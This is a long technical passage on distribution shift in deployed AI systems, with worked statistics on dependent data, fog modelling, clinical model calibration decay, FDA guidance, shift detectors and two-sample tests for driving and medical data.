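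A storm affects a whole fleet at once, as when storms stopped Waymo's Bay Area service in November 2026. Suppose 50 cars drive through each of six storms and none fails. If the 300 drives were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such drives fail. But if a bad enough storm would make every car with the same software fail, the fleet has passed only six independent tests. At the same confidence, those show only that the cars would fail in fewer than 39% of storms. The specification should count each storm as one event unless there is evidence that cars fail independently within it.

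### Comparing models at equal effective sample size

Dependence can also bias comparisons between models trained on different series. In *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, Gahtan and Bronstein (2025) trained networks to predict the next value in artificial series with a known ρ, and measured the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. With 4,096 observations each, a series with ρ = 0.2 has an effective sample size of 2,731 and one with ρ = 0.8 has only 455, so a comparison at equal length favours the model trained on the first.

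Gahtan and Bronstein therefore gave both series an effective sample size of 2,000, which took about 3,000 observations at ρ = 0.2 and 18,000 at ρ = 0.8. The average gap was 0.074 for the weakly dependent series and 0.018 for the strongly dependent one. They conclude that strong dependence can help a network generalize, and that comparing series of equal length can show the opposite.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's p-value of below 0.001 suggests. The standard deviations it reports, 0.081 and 0.036 over 12 runs each, imply a p-value of about 0.04. Training also stopped based on the error on the test data, which leaks a little information about that data into the model.

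A more basic objection is that the formula with ρ gives the effective sample size for estimating a mean, while these networks learn how each value depends on earlier ones. Each step in this kind of series adds random noise, so each step is a new example of that relation. The strongly dependent series provided six times as many examples, which could explain its smaller gap. Matching effective sample sizes still makes sense for comparing averages, such as average detection distance in two cities, but the effective size has to be calculated for the quantity being compared.

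### Testing whether the order of the data matters

A developer who receives a dataset from someone else may not know whether its entries are independent. *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023) presents a test for this that needs only the order in which the data were collected and a measure of similarity between entries. For images, the similarity can be computed from a neural network's features.

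The test finds the ten most similar entries to each entry and notes how far away they are in the collection order. The 8th and 108th entries, for example, are 100 places apart. If order doesn't matter, these distances have the same distribution as the distances between random pairs. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions:

T = max |F(d) − B(d)|

F(d) is the share of similar pairs that are at most d places apart, and B(d) is the same share for all pairs. Shuffling the order 25 times and recalculating T each time shows how large T would be by chance.

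Cummings and colleagues compared their test with a standard test for autocorrelation and a method based on reconstruction error. They used three simulated scenarios of 1,000 points each:

- The averages of ten clusters drift steadily.
- The standard deviation of every cluster rises by half midway through.
- Each point depends on the previous three.

Only the nearest-neighbour test reliably separated all three scenarios from shuffled copies of the same data. The autocorrelation test did well on the third scenario but poorly on the change in variance. The third scenario contains a little drift as well as dependence, because its first three points have a variance of 1 and the fourth already has a variance of 2.22. Cummings and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe its points as identically distributed.

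They also ran four scenarios with CIFAR-10 images. The test gave no systematic alarm for 10,000 images in random order. It detected images sorted by class, a gradual change in the mix of classes, and a block of 250 aeroplanes in the middle of 2,500 images. A score for each image showed where the aeroplanes were.

Successive frames of raw driving video are already known to be dependent, so the test is more useful for images that a supplier describes as independent, or for hospital scans in date order, where a low p-value could indicate a new scanner. The test won't detect dependence if someone shuffled the files before publishing them, even though the near-copies are still there. The test also doesn't estimate ρ or r, so a developer who gets a low p-value still has to work out the effective sample size.

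### Why stationarity is the wrong notion

A process is stationary if its distribution is the same at every point in time. Researchers disagree about whether to define a shift in a data stream as a departure from stationarity. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, call non-stationarity in time series equivalent to concept drift in data streams. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, reject this equivalence. Stationarity concerns the average over every course that a process could have taken, whereas a car or a hospital records only one.

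Their simplest counterexample is a series that takes only the values −1 and 1. A fair coin decides the starting value, and the series switches to the other value once, at a random moment. Across many series, half are at 1 at any given time, so the process is stationary, yet each series contains an abrupt change. In another example, a random rule assigns labels to the data, and a new random rule replaces it at fixed intervals. The average over all possible rules never changes, but a classifier trained under one rule is out of date after the next replacement.

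A process can also be non-stationary yet predictable. A sine wave with an unknown starting point is non-stationary unless every starting point is equally likely, but two readings are almost always enough to predict the rest of the curve. Once a model has captured the cycle, it doesn't need further updating. Daylight follows a roughly similar pattern.

Experiments on such series supported the argument. A change-point detector located the single switch to within two samples whether or not the process was stationary. Two standard stationarity tests gave p-values that did not differ between the stationary and non-stationary versions.

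Hinder and colleagues propose "consistency" as a replacement. The analyst chooses a family of models, such as trends combined with regular cycles. A series is consistent if one model from the family fits the whole series as well as separate models fit its separate stretches. To check this in noisy data, the analyst fits one model to the whole series and averages its errors over short windows. Independent noise largely cancels out, so a large average indicates a stretch that the model does not fit.

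In simulations with jumps, slowed cycles and cycles shifted in time, this method detected the time shifts and the five existing methods did not. The chosen family of polynomials and sine waves suited the simulated curves, but it may not suit fog. Hinder and colleagues also say it is still unclear how much the difference between stationarity and drift matters.

The disagreement with Read and Žliobaitė is narrower in practice than their definitions suggest, since they don't count hotter summers and colder winters as drift either. On both views, a specification should first state the expected cycles and then describe a shift as a departure from them.

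Consistency does not remove the shortage of data. With independent observations, an analyst can study a short period by collecting more data within it. Hinder and colleagues note that in a single dependent series, extra observations in a short window add little, while a longer window may include different conditions. If a camera records fog from 7 to 8 a.m., a higher frame rate would add almost no information, and extending the recording to noon would mostly add footage of clear air.

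## Describing how conditions change over time

A specification can give the correct frequency for every condition and still mislead, because a frequency does not show when a condition starts, how long it lasts or what comes before it.

### Kinds of change

| Kind | In driving | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | A camera lens becomes scratched over several months | The share of older patients grows from year to year |
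| Abrupt | A knock leaves a camera pointing slightly to one side | New software changes how a scanner exports images |
| Seasonal | Low sun during winter rush hours | Influenza every winter |
| Recurring | Fog, at irregular intervals | Laboratory outages, at irregular intervals |

A developer can plan for seasonal changes because they follow the calendar or the clock, but can't know in advance which day a recurring change will return. An alarm that compares this week with last week may never detect a gradual change. How a change is classified also depends on the timescale. Nightfall is gradual for a car on the road, but it doesn't show up in a record with one entry a day.

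For each change, the specification should give the frequency, duration, speed of onset and where it falls in the order of events. Speed of onset determines whether a warning can come in time, which is why NHTSA asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognise fog and alert the driver. If visibility falls steadily from 1,000 metres to 100 over half an hour, a car has 20 minutes before visibility reaches 400 metres, compared with two minutes if the same fall takes three.

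The order of changes matters because one change can alter the effect of the next. A thaw followed by a freeze leaves ice on the road, while the reverse order leaves it wet. Recalibrating a hospital's model accounts for a new scanner only if the hospital installs the scanner first.

### A two-state model of fog

Suppose that fog fills 2% of the time and that an episode lasts 3 hours on average. The simplest model has two states, fog and clear air, with a fixed chance of switching at each step. The share of time in fog is

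mean fog episode / (mean fog episode + mean clear spell) = 3/(3 + 147) = 2%

so clear spells must average 147 hours. In one-minute steps, the chance that fog clears is 1 in 180 and the chance that it arrives is 1 in 8,820. An episode lasts longer than t hours with probability of about exp(−t/3), so about 14% last more than six hours.

Alternatively, each frame from a camera recording 10 frames a second could have a 2% chance of being foggy, regardless of the previous frame.

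| | Independent frames | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in fog | 2% | 2% |
| Average unbroken fog | 0.1 seconds | 3 hours |
| Average clear spell | 5 seconds | 147 hours |
| Arrivals of fog | About 700 an hour | About 58 a year |
| Chance that a given hour has no fog | Practically zero | 97% |
| Chance that a given week has no fog | Practically zero | 31% |

If a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in clear air and 60% in fog, and pedestrians are equally common in both, it finds 94.3% overall under either model. But the car needs different capabilities under each model. If fog lasts a tenth of a second, tracking software can use the previous frame to fill in missed detections. If it lasts three hours, every car in the fleet has to drive safely in fog or find somewhere to stop.

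The models also differ in how much testing they require. If frames were independent, any hour of driving would include many foggy frames. Under the two-state model, nearly a third of week-long tests would include no fog, and even an estimate of the 2% based on a full year of records would have a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points.

A hospital has the same problem with missing blood tests. If one result in 50 is missing at random, a model can often use the patient's other results instead. But if the laboratory's computer link fails for three hours at a time, no patient in the hospital has new results during each outage.

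Real fog occurs less regularly than fog in the model. If all of it falls within four months of the year, those months are foggy 6% of the time, and the clear spells between episodes shrink to an average of 47 hours. This doesn't change the yearly share of foggy time or the average episode length, so the specification also needs a separate chance of fog arriving for each season, and probably for each time of day.

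### Two periods in one hospital's records

Hospital records can reveal such regimes before anyone trains a model. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied 239,246 adult admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database that Jeanselme and colleagues used. They condensed 61 variables, mostly categories of diagnosis and procedure, into three. They then estimated the distribution of those three for each year, measured how much the distributions differed between every pair of years, and plotted the years so that similar ones lie close together.

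On such a map, a gradual trend appears as a continuous path, an abrupt change as a gap, and a seasonal cycle as a loop. This map had only one point per year, so it could not show seasonal cycles. The years formed two groups, roughly 2008 to 2013 and 2015 to 2019, with a transition between them. The three condensed variables kept only 15% of the original variation, but a different method of condensing the data produced the same two groups.

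The main cause was the hospital's move in 2015 from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which raised the number of available codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. The researchers had merged the codes of both editions into shared categories, but some categories still became much more or less common. The link between certain categories and death also changed, which is a concept shift. The share of patients who died stayed stable, so there was no label shift.

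The researchers then trained models on each year to predict death in hospital, and tested every model on all 12 years. Most performance measures were best when the training and test years were both before or both after the coding change.

They also tested whether the grouping of years by data matched the grouping by model performance, and 23 of 24 tests gave p-values below 0.05. These p-values overstate the evidence, because the test assumes the 12 years could be grouped in any order. In one case, the data split after 2014 and the performance after 2013, with a p-value of 0.02. If two series each changed once, at a random point in those 12 years, the changes would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The direct comparison of training and test years is more convincing.

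The paper calls the map an early indicator, but the map shows a gap only after data from the new period arrive. The hospital's own timetable for adopting the new codes would have given an earlier warning. These data also cannot show how fast the change was. To protect patients, the database gives only a three-year window for each admission, so the assigned years can be off by one in either direction, and an overnight switch looks gradual. The main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the analysis with the three-year windows.

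### Four clinical models after deployment

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained the models or changed their alert thresholds during that time. Each model made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

The study measured the calibration slope as well as the AUC. A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The three figures in each cell are for validation, the first six months of service and the period after that.

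| Model | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Model A later had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both come from the same fit, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% has an actual risk of about 65%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% has an actual risk of about 8%. Such errors hardly affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

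Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. This fits A and B well, but not D. In the first six months, D's AUC fell by 0.03 while the confidence interval for its calibration slope still included 1.

The study also varied the length of the early period, which shows roughly how quickly the change set in. Averaged over the four models, the slope was 0.08 below its validation value in the first three months, 0.11 below in the first six and 0.14 below in the first nine. These figures fit an immediate drop of about 0.05 when the models went live, followed by a decline of about 0.02 a month. The initial drop could mean that the validation data were more complete than the live data, but the averages are too imprecise to confirm this.

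The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. Standardised coefficients ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 for missing inputs, with more negative values meaning a closer association with a falling slope. Those for patient demographics ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, and none was clearly different from zero. In A and B, the inputs that were increasingly missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished nursing or medical notes.

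A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as a model runs, whereas confirmed outcomes took one to three days for A and two to eight weeks for C. Missing inputs are therefore a useful early sign, but the study doesn't establish that they caused the decline, because two quantities that both drift over two years will be correlated even if they are unrelated. The pooled analysis adjusts for time, which reduces but doesn't remove this problem. The first six months also cover only half the seasons, so some of the difference between the two periods of service could be seasonal. Kopanitsa warns against treating the size of the declines as typical of other hospitals.

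### When the hospital or the model changes the data

A software upgrade can change an image while the patient and the camera stay the same. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgrade to a system that manages eye scans. The upgrade changed the database structure, and the exported files varied in resolution and in how software outlined the layers of the eye. The researchers also exported one scan in three file formats. A model outlined the retina correctly in one format, left breaks in the outline in another, and missed a faint membrane in the third. The equipment entry in a specification should therefore also include the file format and the date of each upgrade.

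A model can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. Suppose a model alerts staff when a patient's risk of deteriorating is above 30%, and it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk. Staff respond with early treatment, which halves the risk, so 20 patients deteriorate instead of 40. In the records, the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If its developer recalibrates it to 20%, the alerts and the extra treatment stop, and 40 patients in every 100 deteriorate again. At the next review, the model seems to underestimate risk, and the cycle can start over.

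Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of feedback but does not model it. The feedback might explain part of the results, since the calibration slope fell most for A and B, the two models that prompt staff to act through an escalation list or an alert. But the effect could be in either direction, because a sepsis alert may prevent some cases and lead doctors to diagnose others that they would have missed.

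To detect feedback, the hospital should log whether staff saw each alert, what they did and when. Comparing patients whose alerts staff followed with those whose alerts they ignored won't reliably show the effect of feedback, because staff are more likely to act when a patient already looks ill. Running the model before launch without showing staff its predictions gives a cleaner baseline. Feedback has less effect on measurements of missing and late inputs, because the hospital can take them before anyone responds to the prediction, but these measurements don't show whether the prediction was right.

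### What the FDA expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI models. Its main guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use is still a draft from January 2025. The draft encourages developers to monitor performance after release to identify problems such as drift, according to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In August the agency also asked for public views on monitoring generative AI devices in a discussion paper (announced in FDA, 2026).

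The FDA has finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates to a model and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the August 2025 guidance is nonbinding, and a manufacturer can change an approved device without a further application if the change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to identify foreseeable updates now and link each one to data, tests and monitoring.

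A list of expected changes helps a manufacturer plan updates to its model. A hospital usually knows months ahead that it will replace a scanner or adopt new codes, so the plan can state how many images from the new scanner the manufacturer will collect and what accuracy the updated model must reach. Such a plan is much harder to write for an unexpected change in how staff use the model.

Developers also need to choose their own thresholds for action. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommend monitoring, but that methods, thresholds and responses are poorly standardised. A rule that triggered a review when the calibration slope fell below 0.9 would have caught A and B within their first six months, but a rule based on a 0.03 fall in AUC would not have.

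### Models that adapt while running

Some models update themselves during deployment without labels, a technique called test-time adaptation. One common method adjusts the model to make its predictions on new data more confident, in the hope that they also become more accurate. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how quickly such a model can recover after the data change.

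They describe a stream of data by two properties. Distribution shift is how far the distribution moves over time. The analysis divides a changing stream into stretches during which the distribution stays approximately constant, and counts the shifts between them. Temporal correlation is how strongly one batch of data depends on earlier ones. If the dependence between batches i steps apart is at most ϱⁱ, a batch of B examples is worth at least

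B/C, where C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ)

independent examples. This is an effective sample size for the model's updates. With ϱ = 0.25, C is 5 and a batch of 64 is worth about 13. With ϱ = 0.81, C is 37 and the guarantee falls to less than 2.

Recovery time, τ, is the number of steps after a shift until the model's excess error stays below a target ε with high probability. If the signal that the model learns from has no systematic bias, τ is roughly proportional to

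C/(Bα²ε)

where α measures how well that signal agrees with the true error. Zhou and colleagues prove that no method relying only on such noisy, unlabelled signals can improve on this rate, and that a simple method comes within a logarithmic factor of it. In a small simulation, halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the recovery time from 19 steps to 77, close to the predicted factor of four.

For a stream of T steps with K shifts, the share of time during which the error exceeds the target is at most

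δ + (K + 1)τ/T

where δ is the chance of a failure after recovery. In the two-state fog model, fog arrives and clears about 58 times a year, which makes about 117 shifts. If recovery takes 10 minutes, the second term is about 20 hours a year, or 0.2%. Nearly half of those hours fall at the start of fog episodes, however, where they make up 5.5% of all the time in fog. If fog came in single frames, the model would never have time to adapt to it.

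The guarantee covers only excess error, measured against the best nearby version of the model that the unlabelled signal could lead to, and that version may still perform poorly in fog. The proof assumes that the model recovers after each shift in the divided stream. The guarantee also applies only to error targets above a minimum that rises with the largest change in a single step, so it is weakest for abrupt changes such as a knocked camera.

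In an experiment with artificially corrupted photographs, adaptation raised accuracy by 14.7 points on average and helped with all 15 types of corruption when the photographs were in an uncorrelated order. When successive photographs were strongly correlated, it lowered accuracy by 12.7 points and helped with none. α had become negative in the second case, so the updates tended to make the model worse. Developers should therefore test an adapting model on recordings in their original order, because shuffling the frames could make a harmful method look useful.

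### Quick alerts and false alerts

A detector from 2022 makes the cost of a quick alert easy to calculate. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, trained a small neural network to look at two images, one old and one new, and guess which was newer. If nothing has changed, the network can only be right half the time. After n guesses, of which S were correct, the detector's score is

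M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

Each correct guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and each wrong guess multiplies it by 0.54. These factors average 1, so the score has no tendency to grow without a shift. The chance that it ever reaches a threshold C is then at most 1/C, by a theorem of Joseph Doob. The table shows how the threshold affects the delay.

| Limit on false alerts | Threshold | Guesses needed if all are correct | Approximate number if 80% are correct |
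|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 1% | 100 | 13 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 38 |

Luo and colleagues set the detector's threshold to 100 and tested it on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway as evening fell. The detector raised an alert after 14.45 runs on average, close to the minimum of 13, while an older method took 161.18 and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. In 300 trials without a shift, the detector raised two false alerts. The 1% limit on the chance of a false alert applies separately each time the detector is restarted, so an operator who restarted it every week could expect up to one false alert every two years.

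The scoring rule also cannot reliably detect a change that the network recognises less than 62% of the time, because the losses from wrong guesses then outweigh the gains from correct ones and the score tends to shrink. A gentler rule could detect a change that the network recognises 60% of the time, but it would need about 230 guesses.

Luo and colleagues took only one image from each drive because images from the same drive are correlated. This makes the detector slow for a single vehicle. A car that completes two drives an hour needs at least six and a half hours to raise an alert, and by then nearly 90% of fog episodes in the two-state model would be over.

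A fleet of 50 cars could complete 13 drives within minutes, but all of them would be in the same fog. The detector might then raise an alert in each of the year's 58 ordinary fog episodes, even though fog was no more common than before. To find out whether the fog itself had changed, the operator would have to compare new episodes with old ones, using one image from each. Collecting 13 new episodes would take almost three months.

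## Checking a specification against field data

A shift specification predicts what a system will meet in service, so service records can show that it is wrong. To check it, an engineer compares a sample from service with a sample that follows the specification, which can be generated by a simulator or made up of recordings chosen to fit. A two-sample test measures how much the two differ and how often chance alone would produce a difference that large if both came from one distribution. The service sample has to be a random selection of operating time. If a fleet saves only the recordings in which a person intervened, the test may reject a correct specification.

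### One variable at a time

The simplest method tests each variable separately. For visibility, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works as follows:

1. For every visibility v, find the share of the first sample at or below v, F(v), and the same share of the second sample, G(v).
2. Find the largest gap, D = max |F(v) − G(v)|.
3. Reject the specification at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)), where n and m are the numbers of independent observations.

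With 100 observations in each sample, the threshold is 0.19. The specification would fail if 40% of the specified fog episodes but 62% of the recorded ones had a median visibility below 100 metres, a difference of 0.22.

Testing ten independent variables at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of rejecting at least one entry when all ten are correct. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which limits this chance to at most 5% but makes real differences harder to detect. Testing each variable separately also can't detect a change in the correlation between variables, such as detection distance and stopping distance.

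### A kernel two-sample test

A kernel test compares all the variables together. The kernel k(x,y) is a measure of how similar two observations are. A common choice is

k(x,y) = exp(−d²/(2s²))

where d is the distance between the observations and s is a scale that the analyst chooses. The test has three steps:

1. Calculate the average similarity between pairs within the first sample (a), within the second (b), and across the two (c).
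2. Calculate a + b − 2c, an estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy. It is near zero if the samples come from the same distribution.
3. Pool the observations, reassign them to the two samples at random and recalculate, many times. Reject if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

Suppose one sample has visibilities of 80 and 100 metres and the other has 200 and 220. With s = 50 metres, the similarity within each sample is 0.92 and the average similarity across them is 0.07, so the result is 1.7. With s = 1,000 metres, the result is about 0.01, because all four values are close together on that scale.

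Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* that, for suitable kernels, the true discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. With enough data, the test can therefore detect a change in mean, variance, distribution type or correlation, but it doesn't identify which of them changed.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

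*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out a third method:

1. Label the observations in one sample 0 and those in the other 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Reject if the accuracy is significantly above 50%.

With 1,000 independent test observations, the standard error of the accuracy under random guessing is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. For driving data, step 2 should place each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set to avoid leakage.

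*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared all three methods on 130,486 retinal photographs. The separate tests used the output probabilities of a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The classifier test performed best overall. The table shows how often two of the methods detected a shift towards lower-quality photographs after training on 1,000 images.

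| Method and image width | 50 test images | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 512 pixels | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier, 96 pixels | 23% | 45% | 66% | 98% |
| Kernel test, 96 pixels | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |

Detecting subtle shifts takes far more data. Only the classifier detected a shift to patients of a single sex, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time.

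### Too few independent episodes

All three methods, in their usual form, treat observations as independent. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) measured how a kernel test performs when observations are dependent. It compared samples with the same distribution, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected 5% of the time. When each point in one sample depended on the previous one, the shuffling test rejected 53% of the time. When both samples were dependent, it rejected 68% of the time. For artificial sounds, it rejected more than 96% of the time.

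The proposed remedy, the wild bootstrap, replaces shuffling with random multipliers that change slowly, so neighbouring observations get similar multipliers. This reduced false rejections to between 5% and 15%. The method suits a single long recording in which the correlation between observations fades as they get further apart.

When the data come in separate episodes, the engineer should shuffle whole episodes, as in block resampling. Three specified and three recorded episodes can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Swapping the two groups leaves the kernel statistic unchanged, so at least two of the 20 divisions tie for the largest value. The p-value therefore can't fall below 10%, and the test can't reject the specification at the 5% level, however badly it fits. Four episodes on each side give 70 divisions and a minimum p-value of 2.9%.

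Passing a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with only six recorded episodes is weak evidence that a specified distribution is correct. At the 5% level, the test rejects the distribution only if its cumulative distribution function differs from that of the episodes by more than 0.52 at some point.

### Detecting the camera and not the weather

A classifier uses any difference that helps it, including differences unrelated to the specification. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trained networks to identify which of three web collections a photograph came from. The networks were right 84% to 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The collections had different typical image sizes, and resizing every image to a common size leaves traces of its original size. An extra resizing step that blurred those traces reduced accuracy to between 68% and 72%.

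The researchers also gave the networks meaningless computer-generated textures. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-pixel-wide textures to the collection in which that size was most common.

Condensing images into features first doesn't necessarily help. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that the features of widely used image models reflect the camera model and file compression as well as the content. Removing these traces can also remove useful information. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020), using black-and-white masks without colour or texture made cameras almost impossible to identify, but accuracy at the task itself, recognising a product's manufacturer from its printed code, also fell to near chance.

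Saleknia and Sabokrou propose grouping images by content, without using the collection labels, and checking whether the groups match the collections. They found a 47% match and concluded that the collections differ little in content. This would be a poor check on a specification because the groups form around the largest differences in content, so a few extra foggy images would probably not form their own group.

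A control comparison is more useful. If the simulated fog images and the real fog images recorded in service come from different cameras, the engineer can train a second classifier on clear-weather images from the same two sources. If it separates those equally well, the first classifier's result is not evidence that the fog differs. Testing measured quantities, such as the contrast of pedestrians at 50 metres, further reduces the influence of camera differences.

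### Comparing weeks and regions in road tests

A developer whose new software has fewer incidents than the old version needs to know whether it drives better or met easier traffic. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (August 2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues addressed this with road-test data from the Chinese company Didi. They used about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the test car's path. They used a neural network to condense the movements and road layout in each recording into 64 numbers, then tested whether a classifier could use those numbers to distinguish two sets of recordings, both from cars running the same software version.

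| Comparison | Classifier accuracy | 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Different weeks, same region | 53.4% | 0.068 |
| Different regions, same week | 66.5% | 0.330 |

To see what 0.068 means, let A be the cut-ins that the classifier assigns to the first week. If P(A) and Q(A) are the shares of each week's cut-ins that fall in A, then

accuracy = ½ × [1 + P(A) − Q(A)]

so P(A) − Q(A) = 0.068. The classifier has found a group of cut-ins whose share differs by 6.8 percentage points between the weeks. The total variation distance is the largest such difference for any possible group. Apart from sampling error, it is therefore at least 0.068, and it could be larger.

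A different classifier may find more of the difference. The average accuracy in telling weeks apart was 54.9% across six kinds of classifier, which would raise the figure to about 0.10, but only 52.6% across six sizes of training set. A specification that quotes such a figure should therefore state the classifier and the size of its training set. Regions were easier to tell apart than weeks in all these variations.

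The classifier's accuracy is still more informative than its p-value. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, a small shift and a large one both gave a p-value of 0.012, apparently the lowest that their number of shuffles allowed, but the accuracy was 53.1% for the small shift and 64.9% for the large one.

### A detectable shift may barely change performance

Between the two weeks, the share of cut-ins with uncomfortable driving fell only from 6.24% to 6.08%. The classifier responds to any difference in the 64 numbers, including differences that don't affect comfort. Effects can also cancel out, for instance if one week has more U-turns and fewer trucks cutting in. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger shifts also did not consistently come with larger losses of performance.

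One shift can move two measures in opposite directions. In the retinal study by Koch and colleagues, the shift to patients who also had another eye disease was easy to detect. The model was less accurate at deciding who needed referral for these patients than for others (90% compared with 94%), but it found a larger share of their referable cases (82% compared with 58%). A hospital that monitored only accuracy or only sensitivity would miss the opposite change in the other measure.

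A failed two-sample test is a reason to recalculate every safety measure in the specification, because the collision rate can change even when a comfort score stays stable. The test result alone doesn't show that the system has become less safe.

### Carrying an estimate from one day to another

If two days differ only in how often each kind of scenario occurs, reweighting can correct the first day's results. Suppose U-turns make up 2% of scenarios on Monday and 6% on Tuesday, and driving is uncomfortable in 5% of U-turns and 1% of everything else. Monday's overall rate is 1.08%. Giving each U-turn a weight of 6/2 = 3, and everything else a weight of 94/98 = 0.96, changes it to

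0.02 × 3 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.96 × 1% = 1.24%

which is Tuesday's rate.

Lu and colleagues let the classifier find the groups. They average its predictions over each scenario's nearest neighbours and look for places where the average is far from 50%. Between weeks, these included cut-ins by large vehicles, temporary roadworks and U-turns. Scenarios in each group get the ratio of the group's two shares as their weight, up to a limit, and all others keep a weight of 1. The estimate is the weighted average

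Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where ℓᵢ is 1 if scenario i was uncomfortable and 0 otherwise.

They tested this on three more days of driving, each with about 90,000 scenarios of all kinds. The rate on day 1 was 1.100%.

| Target | Actual rate | Error using day 1 unchanged | Reweighted estimate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 1.149% | 4.21% | 1.141% | 0.63% |
| Day 3 | 1.176% | 6.49% | 1.165% | 0.97% |

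The improvement is uncertain. Even if all 90,000 scenarios were independent, the difference between two days' rates would have a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. The actual differences were 0.05 and 0.08 points, so chance could explain them. The remaining errors are much smaller than random variation would usually produce, which suggests that they are small partly by luck. Repeating the test over several months would show whether the improvement is real.

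The result also depends on how many numbers the network uses to represent each scenario. With 128 instead of 64, the classifier still detected a shift, but the method found no groups to reweight.

### Where reweighting has nothing to work with

If sleet makes up 3% of service hours and none of the training data, its weight would be 3% divided by zero. Lu and colleagues leave such groups out of the calculation, which avoids the division but leaves performance in sleet unknown. Suppose a detector finds 94% of pedestrians in all other conditions, and 3% of pedestrians appear in sleet. A specification should then give the detector's overall rate as a range, from 91.2% if it misses everyone in sleet to 94.2% if it misses nobody there.

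Reweighting also assumes that scenarios with the same description have the same expected outcome. If the description omits whether the road is wet, reweighting will treat a U-turn on a dry Monday as equivalent to one on a wet Tuesday. When two regions differ as much as those in the Didi data, the method only reports the shift, because almost every kind of scenario has changed.

### Describing differences in words

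The tests so far can show that two sets of images differ without naming a condition that an engineer could add to the list. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, published a method for this in September 2026. It works in three stages:

1. Cut out every object of one type, such as pedestrians, with some of its surroundings.
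2. Show a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, 20 cut-outs from each set and ask for ten possible differences. Repeat with new samples until there are 30.
3. Score every cut-out in both sets by how well it matches each description, and rank the descriptions by how well these scores separate the sets.

On a benchmark of image sets with known differences, the top-ranked description scored between 0.56 and 0.73 out of 1 on average, depending on the images. The best of the top five descriptions scored between 0.78 and 0.88. A language model assigned the scores, and in a check on another benchmark, its scores agreed with a person's 80% of the time.

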